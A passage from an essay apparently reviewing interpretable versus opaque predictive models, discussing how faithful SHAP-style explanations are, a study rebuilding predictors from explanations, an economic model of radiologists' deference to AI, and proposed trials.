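None of the experiments above used auditors, so the claim that inspecting a model helps them rests on argument. An auditor who reads the three rules for predicting arrest can see that race is not an input, whereas ProPublica had to guess whether COMPAS used it. But the rules don't show whether prior offences partly stand in for race, or whether mistakes affect one group more. To find out, the auditor has to compare outcomes between groups, as she would with an opaque model. Reading a model therefore helps her more when the law forbids a particular input than when it forbids a particular effect.

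### An opaque model with explanations attached

Post-hoc explanations are meant to let developers keep the top-scoring model and still show users how it works. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't fully match the model. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, add that a doctor may learn too little about her patient from even a correct explanation. A heat map shows which region of an X-ray influenced the result, but not what in that region mattered. If the map highlights a diseased part of the lung, she may assume that the network recognised the disease, but it could have responded to the outline of the heart or the texture of the image. Ghassemi and colleagues call explanations for decisions about individual patients a "false hope" and recommend thorough testing, as London does.

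Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much of a model its explanation conveys. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, they argue, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they plot each input's contributions against its values and average the points into a curve. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and add them up. They applied this procedure to four explanation methods and four types of opaque model. On the eight real tables with yes/no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

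| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model, fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence (average prediction at each value of an input) | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted directly to the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects (summed small changes as an input rises) | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

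The additive model's AUC is 0.017 lower than the opaque model's 0.917. Selbæk and Hammer say their results count somewhat against Rudin's position, because a user can get the opaque model's higher AUC and learn nearly as much from the explanation as from the additive model. They add that the results don't settle the dispute, which also concerns issues such as whether people can contest a decision.

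But the opaque model makes the decisions, and the model rebuilt from SHAP reproduces only about 80% of the variation in the opaque model's outputs across all 13 real tables in the study. Most of the missing variation comes from interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more inputs at once. Interactions also account for the opaque model's lead over the additive one, so the explanation leaves out the part of the model that makes it more accurate.

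For example, suppose a lender's model uses whether an applicant recently changed jobs and whether she moved house. People who did both probably relocated for work, so the model gives them a 10% risk of default. It gives the same risk to people who did neither, and 50% to people who did only one. Half of all applicants changed jobs and half moved, independently of each other, so the average risk is 30%.

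For an applicant who changed jobs but didn't move, SHAP attributes 10 of the extra 20 points to the job change and 10 to staying put. For an applicant who did both, each fact subtracts 10 points. The job change's contribution averages zero across everyone who changed jobs, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt model predicts 30% for everybody. The first applicant's explanation adds up correctly, but it doesn't show that moving house would cut her predicted risk by 40 points.

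An additive model would also miss this pattern, but its curves would fully describe how it makes predictions. A doctor can correct it by editing a curve, but editing a curve in an explanation leaves the opaque model's mistake in place.

The accuracy gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The 0.917 is an average over four types of opaque model, so the best one on each table probably scored higher. The additive model, unlike an explainable boosting machine, had no pair terms. Only three of the eight tables are medical; others concern wine, spam and speech sounds.

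Selbæk and Hammer also tested five established measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether their scores fell. Two of the measures, complexity and sparseness, give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. They ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one in only about a third of comparisons, while chance would give half. An organiser who added either measure to a leaderboard as a sign of faithful explanations would often rank the worse explanation higher.

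The study had no human participants and measured how much information an explanation contains. Jabbour's trial measured how clinicians used explanations, and they made little use of them even when the explanations contained an obvious warning.

### When reputation gets in the way

In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use an economic model, rather than an experiment, to describe how a readable system could make decisions less accurate. Suppose a radiologist concludes that a scan shows no cancer, but the software reports that it does. She may have overlooked a spot that the software detected, or she may have seen it and judged it harmless. She can tell which if the software shows its reasons, but has to guess if it shows only a verdict.

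Li and colleagues assume that the radiologist cares how skilled her superiors think she is. If she wanted only to be right, seeing the software's reasons could never make her decisions worse. She can accept a correction about a spot she overlooked, because missing it doesn't reflect on her judgement, but giving way about what a spot means suggests that her judgement is poor. Highly skilled radiologists have good reason to stand firm in such disagreements, and less skilled ones copy them to look equally skilled, even when the software is more likely to be right.

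When a skilled radiologist can't see why the software's reading differs from hers, she can't rule out that she overlooked something, so she defers to the software. Her less skilled colleagues can then defer too without revealing anything about their own judgement.

In an invented example, a hospital has 300 of these disagreements. In 200 of them, the radiologist has overlooked something and the software is right, regardless of who the radiologist is. Everyone accepts these corrections under either design. The other 100 disagreements are about what a spot means. Skilled radiologists handle 20 of these and are always right. In the remaining 80, the software is right 70% of the time.

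When the reasons are visible, every radiologist sticks to their own judgment in those 100 cases and 20 + 24 = 44 decisions are right, compared with 56 when the reasons are hidden and everyone defers to the software. But if skilled radiologists handled 50 of the 100 cases, 65 decisions would be right with visible reasons and 35 with hidden ones. Hiding the reasons therefore helps only when skilled radiologists are scarce. It also has a drawback when the software and the radiologist agree that a scan is clear, because visible reasons might have shown her a spot that she missed and the software discounted.

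Li and colleagues cite evidence that fits their model. People rate doctors as less capable when they use computerised aids. Radiologists rely on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is finding a spot, than for breast imaging, where the main difficulty is interpreting one. In one company, staff complied more with an opaque inventory algorithm than with a readable one that performed about as well. None of this shows that reputation is the cause. For example, information overload could also explain the inventory result.

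The conclusion also depends on the kinds of error people and software make. In the main version of the model, neither ever detects a spot that isn't there. Li and colleagues show that a low rate of such false alarms doesn't change the conclusion, but if false alarms were the only errors of this type, hiding the reasons would make the software less persuasive. The advantage may also disappear if someone later checks who was right. A hospital that worries about reputation could also let its radiologists consult a readable system in private before they record a decision.

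### Trials that would settle it

Researchers should give professionals the same predictions and vary only what comes with them: nothing, the formula of a readable model, or a post-hoc explanation. Another group should receive meaningless explanations. If professionals do as well with these as with real ones, they are not using the content of the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which the researchers shuffled the contributions to the prediction among a patient's features without telling the doctors.

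In Jabbour's trial, half of the predictions came from a biased model. Errors are usually rarer in practice, and doctors may check less carefully when they seldom find one, so a trial should use a realistic error rate and report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Judging by the width of Jabbour's confidence interval, a similar trial would need about 900 clinicians for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit from explanations, and about 4,300 for a 2.3-point benefit.

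To test the reputation model, researchers could also let supervisors see some clinicians' responses to the AI but not others'. If Li and colleagues are right, clinicians who can see the AI's reasons will reject more good advice when a supervisor can see their responses.

Studies should give developers and auditors different tasks. Teams of developers should try to find and repair a planted fault, and researchers should then measure the repaired model's errors on new patients. Teams of auditors should judge whether a model uses a forbidden input and whether it treats one group worse. For both tasks, half of the teams should get a readable model and half an opaque one that they can only query.

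If developers repaired more faults in readable models but doctors made no better decisions with them, a hospital could require readable models from its suppliers and show its doctors only the prediction, with a warning when a patient is unusual. If neither group did better with readable models, the hospital would have little reason to accept an AUC even 0.017 lower.
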